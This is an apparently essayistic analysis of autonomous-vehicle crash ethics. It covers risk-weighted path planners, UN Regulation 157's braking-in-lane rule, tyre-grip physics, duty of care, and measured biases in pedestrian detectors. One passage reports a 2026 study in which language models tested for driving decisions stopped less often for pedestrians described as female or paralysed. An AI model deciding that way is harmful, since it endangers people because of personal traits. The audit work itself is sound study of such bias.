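| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Mixed | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the mixed one caused 56% less harm to unprotected road users but 6% more to its own car. Harm to people in other vehicles also rose by about a third, from 3.16 to 4.23. These two figures come from subtracting the harm to unprotected road users from the harm to everyone outside the car.

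The selfish planner caused only 2% more harm overall, but the two planners differed by a factor of two in the harm they did to people not enclosed in a vehicle. Hölzer similarly warns that a system can reduce the number of crashes while shifting danger onto vulnerable road users.

The planner that minimised only total risk did almost as well as the mixed planner for unprotected road users, and slightly better for everyone combined. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore seems to come from counting other people's risk at all, and very little from the extra principles.

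The worst-off principle, used on its own, caused nearly as much harm as a planner that ignored risk, and more harm to unprotected road users than the selfish planner did. A planner that disregards probability will accept a likely collision to avoid a slightly worse one that almost certainly won't happen. This counts against the Munich version of the principle more than against Leben's, which takes probability into account.

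These figures do not predict what would happen on real roads. Many scenarios were so hard that the winning programs in a 2023 competition solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in another. Because the other road users followed fixed tracks and could not brake for the car, some drove slowly into the back of it, and the researchers had to leave out the responsibility term. Collisions were also few, so small differences between planners could be due to chance.

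In most scenarios, the planners' paths differed so little that a spectator could hardly have told them apart. In a few, the paths that ranked best under the different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

### Principles that conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the same journal. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly conflict in some scenarios.

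The worst-off term illustrates the first problem. Rawls wanted the worst-off to have priority in a society's basic institutions, under which people spend their whole lives, whereas the planner applies the idea to the most severe injury that might result from one manoeuvre. The three-path example illustrates the second problem, since minimising total risk favours the wall and equalising risk favours the cyclist's lane.

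Medical ethicists have had a similar argument for decades. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress work from four principles, including respecting a patient's choices and avoiding harm. Bernard Gert and his colleagues object that a list of principles cannot settle conflicts between those principles without a theory behind it. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides.

Geisslinger sees the conflicts between principles as the reason to use several, since each can correct the others' mistakes. The thesis also shows that the terms are not duplicates. Across the 2,000 scenarios, total risk and equality were moderately correlated (0.43), while the worst-off term had almost no correlation with a combination of the other two (0.06).

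A weighted sum addresses the charge of inconsistency better than the charge about context, because it always produces a decision, even when its parts disagree. But the weights need a justification, and none of the four principles provides one. According to the thesis, letting one person's benefit outweigh another's risk is explicitly in line with the German ethics commission's position. That claim is too strong, because the commission allowed programming to reduce injuries but forbade offsetting victims against one another.

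### Risk from other people's viewpoint

Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues made a different criticism in February 2026, in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. They argue that most planners, including the Munich one, estimate risk only from the car's own viewpoint, although two road users about to meet may face quite different risks. The risks may differ because one would suffer more in a collision, as when a car meets a truck, or because one knows less about what the other will do. For example, a car's software may have its exact path planned as it overtakes through another driver's blind spot, but the move will surprise that driver.

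The first part of the criticism seems unfair to the Munich planner, which calculates harm separately for each side from that side's mass and speed. The second part is new. The planner accounts for the car's uncertainty about other people but not their uncertainty about the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate every risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's uncertainty about the car. They compare three costs:

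- Egoistic, J_e: the risks to the car, as the car sees them.
- Altruistic, J_a: the risks to the others, from their viewpoints.
- Collective, J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2.

The planner minimises one of these costs but also favours progress along its route. Models of what other people expect from the car are still crude, so the researchers set those people's uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two.

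Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic cost did worst overall. It put the car in considerably more danger and often protected other people little better than the collective cost did.

A passenger would notice the changes in the car's behaviour. In one left turn at a junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and slowed to take a larger gap when they could not.

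The percentages should be interpreted with caution because they measure the same quantity that the planner was designed to reduce. Geisslinger also counted the harm in simulated collisions, which is a more independent test. The other vehicles in these simulations could not react, so the results cannot show how much danger comes from surprising a real driver, and that danger is the main reason for considering the driver's viewpoint.

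In an unavoidable crash, the collective cost works much like the total-harm rule. If its planner also counted the danger from hitting a wall, it would take path C in the three-path example, as would an altruistic car. An egoistic car would brake and hit the pedestrian. The collective cost has no term for equality or the worst-off, so its designers don't have to decide how to weight different principles, but they still make a moral choice by weighting the car and everyone else equally.

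### Who sets the weights

The 2023 paper leaves the weights and the risk limit to a "social consensus" of all road users, and suggests that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different settings. Individual settings would raise the same problems as the ethical knob.

Geisslinger tried to find a consensus with an online survey. Participants answered nine questions, each offering two ways of dividing danger between two unnamed people. In the sample question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. The second option gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 either way. Someone who cares most about avoiding the most severe harm should choose the first option, and someone who cares most about equality should choose the second. The researchers used the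 nine answers to calculate the weights that best fitted each person.

After Geisslinger removed people who had answered any question in under two seconds, 247 remained. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of these three principles could explain all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. So the principles seem to capture much of how these people thought.

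However, they were not representative of road users. About 80% were men, most were between 20 and 30, and most were German, because the researchers had advertised mainly on LinkedIn and in their journal article. They also disagreed widely, and the weights they gave the worst-off ranged over about 85 percentage points. The average of such different views is a compromise that few of them may have chosen, so it can hardly be called a consensus.

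Participants judged the danger to two strangers as outside observers, although the thesis describes them as behind a veil of ignorance. People behind Rawls's veil will have to live with the result and do not know which place will be theirs. Someone who might be the one facing a 20% chance of the worst possible harm could well answer differently.

The probabilities in the survey were also much higher than those in traffic. To make them easy to grasp, the survey showed each person as a group of ten, so the smallest chance it could show was 10%. In the simulations, the average risk to the car with the mixed planner was about 3 in 100,000. Ignoring probability does limited damage when every probability is at least 10%, but much more when most are tiny. This may be why people gave the worst-off principle a third of the weight even though it performed so badly by itself.

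Even a perfect survey of the weights would leave several choices to the developers. They tuned the exponent γ to bring the worst-off term into the same range as the others, and survey participants had no say in it. A harm of 1.0 counts twice as much as a harm of 0.5 when γ is 1, and 16 times as much when γ is 4. The developers also choose how much less a responsible person's risk should count and how much risk is acceptable. A regulator would therefore need to know more than the weights to tell whom a manufacturer's cars would protect.

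## Braking in lane by default: UN Regulation 157

A regulator can avoid choosing weights by having the car brake in its lane unless a swerve is clearly safe. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes roughly this approach. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for the driver on motorways and similar roads. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

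A car with such a system is not autonomous in the sense used so far, because somebody must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over when the system signals. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The 2023 text raised the speed limit from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

In a sudden emergency, the software has to act without the driver's help. It normally waits at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts to stop the car. Hölzer points out that such a request is useless moments before a collision. The system may also suppress the driver's steering or braking if that input would lead to a crash.

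### When the car may leave its lane

The regulation treats a collision as imminent if the car cannot avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, that includes any stationary obstacle within about 19 m. The system must then brake, as hard as necessary, and may also steer. It needs no special justification to steer within its lane, but it may cross a lane marking only on these conditions:

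- The swerve must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's new path.
- It must not force another vehicle in the new lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The car also needs enough information about what is in front of, beside and behind it. If the system could have detected the danger earlier, it should aim to avoid swerving across lanes, presumably because it should have slowed down in time. The regulation does not define "unmanageably". For ordinary lane changes, it generally allows a car to make the vehicle behind slow by at most 3 metres per second each second.

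These conditions seem stable. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four later supplements to the regulation and mentions no change to these conditions. Another supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, mainly concerns how national authorities consult each other, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

The regulation also draws a line between crashes that the system has to prevent and those it may be unable to prevent. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts into the lane ahead. If its sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time left before a collision is more than

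v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. With a difference of 36 km/h (10 m/s), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. If the vehicle cuts in closer than that, the regulation accepts that there may be a crash. The system must still not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

### The three-path example under the regulation

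The example has a pedestrian and a cyclist, so the regulation applies to it only by analogy. Steering left (path B) fails the second condition because the cyclist is in the car's new path. Steering into the wall (path C) meets the second and third conditions, since a wall is not a road user, but it raises the occupant's risk of death from 0 to 28 in 1,000, so it is less safe for the occupant than braking. The car therefore brakes in its lane (path A), which leads to 40 deaths per 1,000 crashes, the most of the three paths.

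Whether the first condition rules out the wall depends on how one reads "at least as safe". If the phrase refers to everyone's risk added together, the wall meets the condition, with 28 deaths compared with 40. But the wording suggests that a swerve must be safe for both the occupants and everyone else. Another clause supports this stricter reading because it requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", and driving into a wall is another collision. The drafters may not have had such a case in mind, since the first condition compares swerving with "avoiding" a collision by braking, which is impossible in an unavoidable crash.

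The result is the same as under an occupant-first rule, but the two rules differ in other cases. In the earlier variation with a truck close behind, the occupant-first car steered at the cyclist to cut its occupant's risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The regulation forbids that swerve. It would let an empty car hit the wall, because this would make nobody less safe than braking would. Whether the cyclist wears a helmet makes no difference, because the cyclist is in the new path either way.

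UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for cars that need no driver. One of these, a draft Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

A companion text, written under an agreement that includes the United States, is less specific about crashes than Regulation 157. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a draft that requires the system to drive without causing a collision and to aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The first requirement counts against steering at the cyclist, and the second could favour steering into the wall if severity means total harm.

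### Hölzer's case for braking

Hölzer argued in December 2025 that braking should be the default in every crash of this kind. He works for Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg and presents its views as his own. Mercedes-Benz would benefit from the rule, which usually protects the people in the car without requiring the company to say that it puts them first. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

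His main point is that nobody can predict the consequences of a swerve well enough. A car may leave its lane only if it can reliably estimate the extra risk and tell whether that risk is acceptable. Other road users, including some the sensors have missed, may react unpredictably. Leaving the road brings uneven ground, hidden obstacles and the danger of rolling over. Hölzer thinks German law leads to the same conclusion as Regulation 157, because a car can follow a duty to reduce harm only if it can foresee how much harm a manoeuvre will cause.

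He also argues from respect for the law. Most such dilemmas would probably begin with someone breaking a traffic rule, and he questions weighing law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger. He cites the Moral Machine's visitors, who preferred to spare people crossing legally. Hölzer calls this preference as prominent as the one for sparing the young, but it was weaker.

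This second argument is less convincing, because the person in the lane is often not the one who broke the law. The man who died in Dallas was in the Waymo's lane because a speeding SUV had thrown him there. A small child who runs into the road has not broken the law in any sense that should count against the child. A car that brakes in its lane puts the risk on whoever is ahead of it, and that person is only sometimes responsible for the danger.

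### Tyre grip and the friction circle

The philosopher Rebecca Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, used physics to reach a similar conclusion. A car brakes and turns through its tyres' limited grip on the road. Grip used for steering is not available for braking, so a car that swerves hits things at a higher speed than one that only brakes. If it needs more grip than the tyres have, they slide, and sliding tyres grip less than rolling ones. The car may then spin and hit something side-on, where it protects its occupants poorly. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact at 3% in a frontal crash and 25% when the car is struck in the side.

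Engineers represent the limit with a friction circle. Plot braking on one axis and sideways acceleration on the other, and every combination that the tyres can manage lies inside a circle. With the 8 metres per second every second assumed earlier for full braking, the limit is:

(braking)² + (sideways acceleration)² ≤ 8²

The table applies this to the car travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. It assumes that both the steering and the brakes take effect at full strength after 0.2 seconds, which makes swerving look a little better than it is.

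| Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Braking left (m/s²) | Forward speed after 10 m | Distance moved sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 32 km/h | 0 m |
| 4.0 | 6.9 | 35 km/h | 0.75 m |
| 6.4 | 4.8 | 40 km/h | 1.07 m |
| 8.0 | 0 | 50 km/h | 1.08 m |

Davnall is right that any steering reduces stopping power, but a moderate swerve reduces it only a little. The braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The paper describes them as added together. If they were, sideways acceleration of 4.0 would leave only 4.0 for braking, and the car would reach the pedestrian at 42 km/h instead of 35. An all-out swerve would be pointless at this distance. As the last row shows, it moves the car barely a centimetre further than the swerve in the row above and gives up all the braking.

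A sideways movement of 0.75 m is enough to miss a pedestrian who has only just stepped into the car's path. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it could do this without crossing a line, and Regulation 157 would not prohibit the movement. But swerving reduces braking, so if the car still hits someone, it does so at a higher speed. Davnall cites a study in which a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. If the risk rises by a constant percentage with each km/h, an extra 3 km/h increases it by about a quarter.

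The argument is weaker on the fast roads that the regulation was written for. At 130 km/h, a car needs about 82 m to brake to a stop but travels only 41 m during the 1.13-second swerve from the simulator study. A car that only braked for a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead would hit it at about 67 km/h. Davnall considers sharp swerves at such speeds absurdly risky, and they may well be in heavy traffic or on a wet road. But if the next lane is empty, a controlled swerve could prevent the crash, which is presumably why the regulation permits lane crossings.

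Davnall claims to have solved only single-vehicle cases. In one harder case, a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is following too closely. Full braking would endanger the people in the car to protect a tarpaulin, but before braking gently instead, the car has to identify the object reliably. In another, a truck comes head-on. Braking hardly softens the collision, but it gives the truck's driver more room to correct and lets the car turn more sharply if there is space to escape. Davnall thinks an emergency stop is still worth considering as a general policy here, which is a much weaker claim than the one about single-vehicle cases.

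### The duty of care

Researchers at Stanford University and the carmaker Ford have proposed a related rule based on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people. The car would owe this duty to every road user, and would leave its lane to avoid a crash only if doing so breached no duty to anyone else. Stanford Magazine's *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018) gives the example of a car that could swerve to miss a cyclist but would risk hitting another vehicle head-on. Under this rule the car should not swerve, because it owes the people in the other vehicle the same care as the cyclist.

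In the three-path example, the rule excludes steering into the cyclist. Whether it also excludes steering into the wall depends on the duty of care to the car's occupant. If exposing a passenger to a 2.8% risk of death breaches that duty, the car has to brake. Hitting the pedestrian need not be a breach, because a duty of care requires only reasonable care. A car that approached at a sensible speed and braked as hard as it could has arguably met that duty.

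The duty also applies before the emergency, which is an advantage over a rule that covers only the last second. A car that drives too fast past a row of parked vans has breached its duty to a pedestrian before that person appears. NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica crash raised the same issue about a car outside a school. But the rule doesn't make clear what a car should do once it has breached its duty to the person ahead. One could argue that its occupant should then bear more of the risk, although the occupant didn't choose the speed either.

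Reasonable care allows small risks that a strict reading of Regulation 157 does not. A car that moves into the next lane well ahead of another vehicle slightly endangers that vehicle's occupants, but few courts would call that careless. But courts decide such questions afterwards and case by case, and developers would still have to express "reasonable" as a number.

### What the maker answers for

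Davnall argues that an emergency stop gives a car's designers a reasonable legal defence, because it is consistent with common principles of road law. The defence is good when the only alternatives are to hit somebody else or seriously endanger the occupant. Even then, the maker knew in advance that people in the car's lane would die under a rule of braking in lane. If a regulator required the rule, the regulator and the maker share responsibility.

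The defence is much weaker if the next lane was empty. Regulation 157 says that an emergency manoeuvre "may" include steering, and it forbids lane crossings by cars that lack the necessary sensors. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a car which never leaves its lane complies. But if that car kills someone whom a competitor's car would have safely steered around, the death was foreseeable and preventing it would have put nobody else at risk. It is hard to see why a policy of always braking should excuse the company, especially as the regulation also imposes a general duty to avoid a collision where the car can safely do so.

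The regulation also requires the system to anticipate danger and adapt its speed to the conditions. A manufacturer that follows the braking rule can therefore still be at fault if its car approached a pedestrian too fast.

### Ten people in the lane

If ten pedestrians are in the lane, each with a 40 in 1,000 risk of death, braking leads to 400 deaths per 1,000 crashes, while hitting the wall still leads to 28. On a strict reading, the regulation requires the car to stay in its lane because the wall is less safe for the occupant. It would require this even if the wall were a soft hedge and the occupant's risk were only 1 in 1,000, a result very few people would defend.

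Hölzer's argument from uncertainty is a good reason to brake only when the totals are close. With one pedestrian, the total is 28 for swerving into the wall and 40 for braking, so braking becomes the better choice if the swerve is really about one and a half times as dangerous as the car calculated. Errors of that size seem likely. With ten pedestrians, the swerve would have to be more than 14 times as dangerous as calculated for braking to be better.

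Davnall argues that the number of people at risk cannot justify a swerve, however tempting that idea is, because the car cannot count them. Its sensors detect a crowd from the side, so if they pick up three people in the road and two on the pavement, a third or fourth may be standing behind the two. People may also scatter, and children who run into the road may jump back towards the pavement just as the car turns that way. These are serious objections to swerving towards people, but they have much less force when the alternative is a wall or an empty hard shoulder, because there is nobody there to count.

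Regulators could keep the default and add an exception. The car would brake unless a swerve would reduce the total risk several times over and expose nobody who wasn't already in danger to more than a small, fixed risk. With a limit of 5 in 1,000, the car would swerve into the hedge but not into the wall, even to save ten people. Regulators would have to choose both the limit and the required reduction in risk, which brings back part of the problem that the default was supposed to avoid.

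### Whether braking is neutral

Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair describe not swerving as a conscious decision to let fate take its course. Hölzer also notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to develop the trolley problem, eventually gave up the view that a bystander may turn the trolley. If it is wrong to redirect a danger towards someone who was safe, there is a good defence for keeping a car in its lane.

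An autonomous car cannot do nothing, as a bystander in the trolley problem can by leaving the switch alone, because the software is already driving it. Davnall assumes that the car brakes as hard as it can whichever way it steers, and staying in lane is one of several manoeuvres the software could carry out. Krügel and a co-author argue that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" do not avoid the ethical questions, because autonomous cars also distribute risk between road users in ordinary traffic.

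The rule does not depend on who the people are or how many there are, but it is less impartial between pedestrians and the car's occupants. The person straight ahead of a car in a city is often on foot, while hitting the wall would endanger the people inside the car. A company that adopts the default can therefore predict that pedestrians will bear most of the risk in crashes like the three-path example, though not which pedestrians.

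Passengers may not want that much protection, since the participants in Krügel's German survey were willing to share the risk. They chose manoeuvres that differed significantly from mere collision avoidance.

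## Unequal detection: pedestrian detectors and whom they miss

Every crash-choice rule described so far assumes that the car has detected everyone around it. If the perception software fails to detect somebody, the path planner gives that person's risk no weight. A car can therefore treat two groups unequally without any rule that ranks them, because its detector misses people in one group more often.

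### What a missed person costs

In the three-path example, suppose the car detects the pedestrian but not the cyclist. Steering left (path B) then appears to carry a risk of 5 in 1,000 for the pedestrian and 1 in 1,000 for the occupant, a total of 6 instead of 31. A car that minimises total harm would have hit the wall if it had detected the cyclist, but now it steers left. A car that follows the worst-off rule steers left either way, but missing the cyclist lowers the highest risk it calculates for that path from 25 to 5. It would therefore steer left even if the cyclist were almost certain to die.

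Suppose the detector misses one cyclist in 20 from one group and one in five from another. Under the total-harm rule, a cyclist from the first group faces an average risk of 1.25 deaths per 1,000 such crashes, and a cyclist from the second faces 5. The second group's risk is four times as high, even though the formula gives both groups' lives equal weight.

Braking in lane is safer than swerving in this respect, because it does not send the car towards a cyclist it has failed to detect. But the car still has to detect the pedestrian before it can brake for them.

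Late detection also does harm. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 m in 0.3 seconds. If it detects a pedestrian 0.3 seconds late, it hits them at about 29 km/h when it would otherwise have stopped just short of them. For the pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead, the same delay raises the impact speed from 32 to 43 km/h.

### Skin tone, age and a corrected result

Researchers usually test detectors on street photographs in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The software draws its own boxes, and a pedestrian counts as detected if the two boxes overlap enough. Usually, the area they share must be at least half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the software does not detect.

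*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight versions of two common detectors for differences by skin tone. The test used 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin from BDD100K, a collection of images from New York and the San Francisco area. Detectors were scored on average precision, which rises as they find more people and falls with false alarms. When the detected box had to overlap the labelled box by at least 75%, a strict requirement, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. With the usual 50% requirement, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

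The detectors therefore detected both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. An inaccurate box could make a planner misjudge where someone is, though that is a smaller problem than missing them. The gap at 75% remained when the researchers left out partly hidden people, and a similar gap appeared in daytime images. The gap reversed at night, but the night images included only 15 people with darker skin.

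*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found a more consistent difference by age. All 24 top methods on a standard benchmark missed children more often than adults.

A larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), tested eight detectors for differences by age, sex and skin tone. It used 8,311 images from four collections, with age labels for 20,115 people. The first version reported that the detectors' miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned than for light-skinned people. King's College London publicised that figure in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

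Two of the eight detectors accounted for nearly all of the gap. YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 38.8% of dark-skinned people, compared with 8.1% and 10.8% of light-skinned people. For the other six, the difference averaged about 0.2 percentage points. In the later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average gap across all eight fell to 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In that version, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed only 3.5% and 3.8% of dark-skinned people in dry-weather images, so the original figures probably came from a measurement error.

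The corrected result agrees with the 2019 study in showing almost no gap at 50% overlap. Both studies used skin-tone labels from the same image collection. The later study included only 789 dark-skinned people, so it could easily have missed a true difference of two or three points.

The age gap remained after the revision. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and every detector missed children more often. The average difference between men and women was 1.2 percentage points and not significant, though the detectors missed women more often at night.

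### The audits of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have tested more recent detectors on more people, and some have looked at posture instead of identity. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The average miss rate was 22.5%. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people whose legs suggested walking. For people seen from the side, it was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car.

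Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These weaknesses matter in a crash because people crossing the road usually appear side-on, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car may at first have their legs hidden.

The detectors that missed the fewest pedestrians also tended to have the smallest gaps between groups. Cascade R-CNN, the best of them, missed 5.6% of pedestrians, and its miss rates for people seen from the side and from behind differed by 2.5 percentage points.

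Newer evidence suggests that differences in basic detection by sex and skin tone are small. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a recent detector, YOLO11, on two collections with about 85,000 labelled people in total. It did slightly better on men and people labelled white in one collection, and on women and people with darker skin in the other. If the detector had a strong bias, the differences would probably have gone the same way in both. But these were general photographs, many of them unlike what a car's camera records at night.

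Neither of these 2025 studies tested age, so they do not show whether newer detectors have narrowed the largest gap in the earlier research.

Researchers have also begun to audit what software does after it detects a pedestrian. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models, which some researchers propose using to make driving decisions. An image model described real street photographs in words, and the team checked and edited the descriptions, keeping 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian wanted to cross. They then added personal features and left everything else unchanged.

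The small model Qwen-3 chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the description did not mention the pedestrian's gender, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was described as female. It stopped for 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o stopped at high rates for all groups, with few significant differences between them.

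None of these models was driving a real car, so we can infer little about robotaxis from the results. But they do show that software can discriminate against someone it has correctly detected. Human drivers discriminate too. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

### From photographs to cars on the road

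The detectors in these audits worked from single camera images, while deployed cars may combine cameras with lidar and radar. In *DeepFusion* (2022), a lidar-only system had an average precision of 77.1% for pedestrians. Adding cameras raised the score by 6.6 points, and adding both cameras and radar raised it by 7.5. Lidar also supplies its own light, which should reduce problems caused by poor street lighting.

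A car also gets several chances to detect each person as it approaches. If misses were independent, a detector with the average miss rates that Li and colleagues found would miss an adult three times in a row 1.3% of the time and a child 8.5% of the time. Both are much less likely to be missed in all three images than in one, but the child is six times as likely as the adult to be missed in all three, compared with about twice as likely in a single image. Misses are not independent, because a van that hides a child in one image probably hides the child in the next, so the real figures would lie between these and the single-image rates.

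Outsiders cannot easily check how well deployed systems detect different groups of pedestrians. Waymo's public crash figures separate pedestrians from cyclists and motorcyclists, but they do not include miss rates for children and adults or for people with different skin tones. A low overall injury rate shows that the system detects most people in time, but it could still miss people in a small group much more often than others.

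### Where the gaps come from

Some of the inequality arises because children look smaller to a camera. A 1.2 m child 20 m away looks as tall as a 1.8 m adult 30 m away. Li and colleagues found that children tended to have smaller bounding boxes, as did the pedestrians the detectors missed. This is good evidence that size matters, but it does not show how much of the age gap would remain if children and adults had boxes of the same size.

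Lidar does not remove this problem. *nuScenes* (2019) explains that cars reflect more laser points than pedestrians and bicycles because cars are larger and more reflective. A child two-thirds as tall and wide as an adult presents less than half the area, so fewer than half as many laser points would hit the child at the same distance. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends pairing lidar with cameras partly because lidar is worse at recognising pedestrians and cyclists.

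A pedestrian's size should matter less in the final second before a crash, when the person is close and fills more of the image. Posture and obstruction may matter more then. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests on pedestrians who appeared larger in the images and found the same weaknesses.

Training data are another source of unequal detection. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) reports that driving datasets contain too few children and people with disabilities. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a collection of more than 17,000 images that includes people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. All the images come from indoor settings such as hospitals, so they do little to train a detector to recognize a wheelchair user crossing a wet street at dusk.

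An unbalanced dataset does not always produce unequal detection. A King's College London press release blamed the skin-tone gap largely on training images that feature more light-skinned people. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers corrected their figures, although the images may still be unbalanced.

Developers also influence the result by choosing what the software optimises. Standard training gives every example the same weight, so a group with 3.5 times as many examples can have 3.5 times as much influence. Wilson and colleagues tried counting errors on darker-skinned people three times as heavily. At 75% overlap, the score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed by only 1.2 percentage points, from 6.3 to 5.1.

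Further training can narrow one gap and widen another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general detector, YOLOv12-S, on additional pictures of pedestrians, the extra misses caused by a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points. That is a bad tradeoff if most of the people in danger are crossing the road, and so are seen from the side.

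Comparing detectors by their overall miss rate can hide these differences. Children made up only 3% of the people with age labels in the study by Li and colleagues. With that share, if one detector missed 24% of children and another missed 44%, but both missed adults at the same rate, their overall miss rates would differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A developer might not notice the difference, or might choose the worse detector because it runs slightly faster.

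Developers also decide how confident the software must be before it treats something as a person, and this choice affects who gets hit. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised that threshold from 25% to 75%, the miss rate of the larger YOLOv12 model rose from 18.9% to 51.3%, and the gap for people standing still widened from 12.1 to 15.7 points. A lower threshold catches more people but makes the car brake for more shadows and signposts.

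### Testing for age without driving by age

Testing whether a detector misses children requires labelling the people in test photographs by age. The wording of Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal features does not prohibit this, because the ban concerns what the car does when it cannot avoid endangering someone. The labels can be kept in the laboratory, since the car's planner never needs them.

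Privacy is a more practical obstacle to testing. European data protection law protects information about ethnic origin and health more strongly than information about age or sex, so a company may find it hardest to test for the forms of discrimination that people worry about most. Safeguards against profiling can also hinder audits. GPT-4o refused to guess the ethnicity or gender of pedestrians in images, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out of that part of their study.

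One way to avoid this problem is to test physical properties that affect detection directly, such as height in the image, posture, contrast with the background and how much of the body is visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' software calculated posture from the positions of people's joints, without anyone recording age or sex. A regulator could similarly require a car to detect a 1.1 m dummy on a test track as reliably as a 1.7 m one, which would protect small adults as well as children. Such tests would not reveal a problem that nobody had thought to measure, such as poor recognition of a particular kind of wheelchair.

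Paired tests can cover some of those cases. A simulator can show the same street twice and change only the pedestrian's skin tone or walking aid, much as Yoldas and colleagues changed one phrase in a description. For images, they instead had the model estimate each pedestrian's features, then checked whether its decisions varied with those estimates. This method needs no true personal data, but it shows only how the model treats people it classifies as members of a group. If it often misclassifies people, the group's actual members may be treated differently.

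Correcting a detection gap can be harder to reconcile with the ban than measuring one. If a developer lowers the confidence threshold only for children, the car must first recognise them as children, which a detector that often misses them is unlikely to do well. The developer can avoid this problem by lowering the threshold for every small, upright shape. Giving children more weight during training also avoids it, because the finished detector can then detect people without estimating their age.

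### Bull bars and harm that shows only in totals

Even with perfect detectors, software could shift danger between groups by amounts too small to see in any one crash. In 2019, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compared this with bull bars, the metal frames some drivers fit to the front of their cars. The bars protect the car in a collision but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. After a particular death, it may be impossible to say whether the pedestrian would have survived without the bars.

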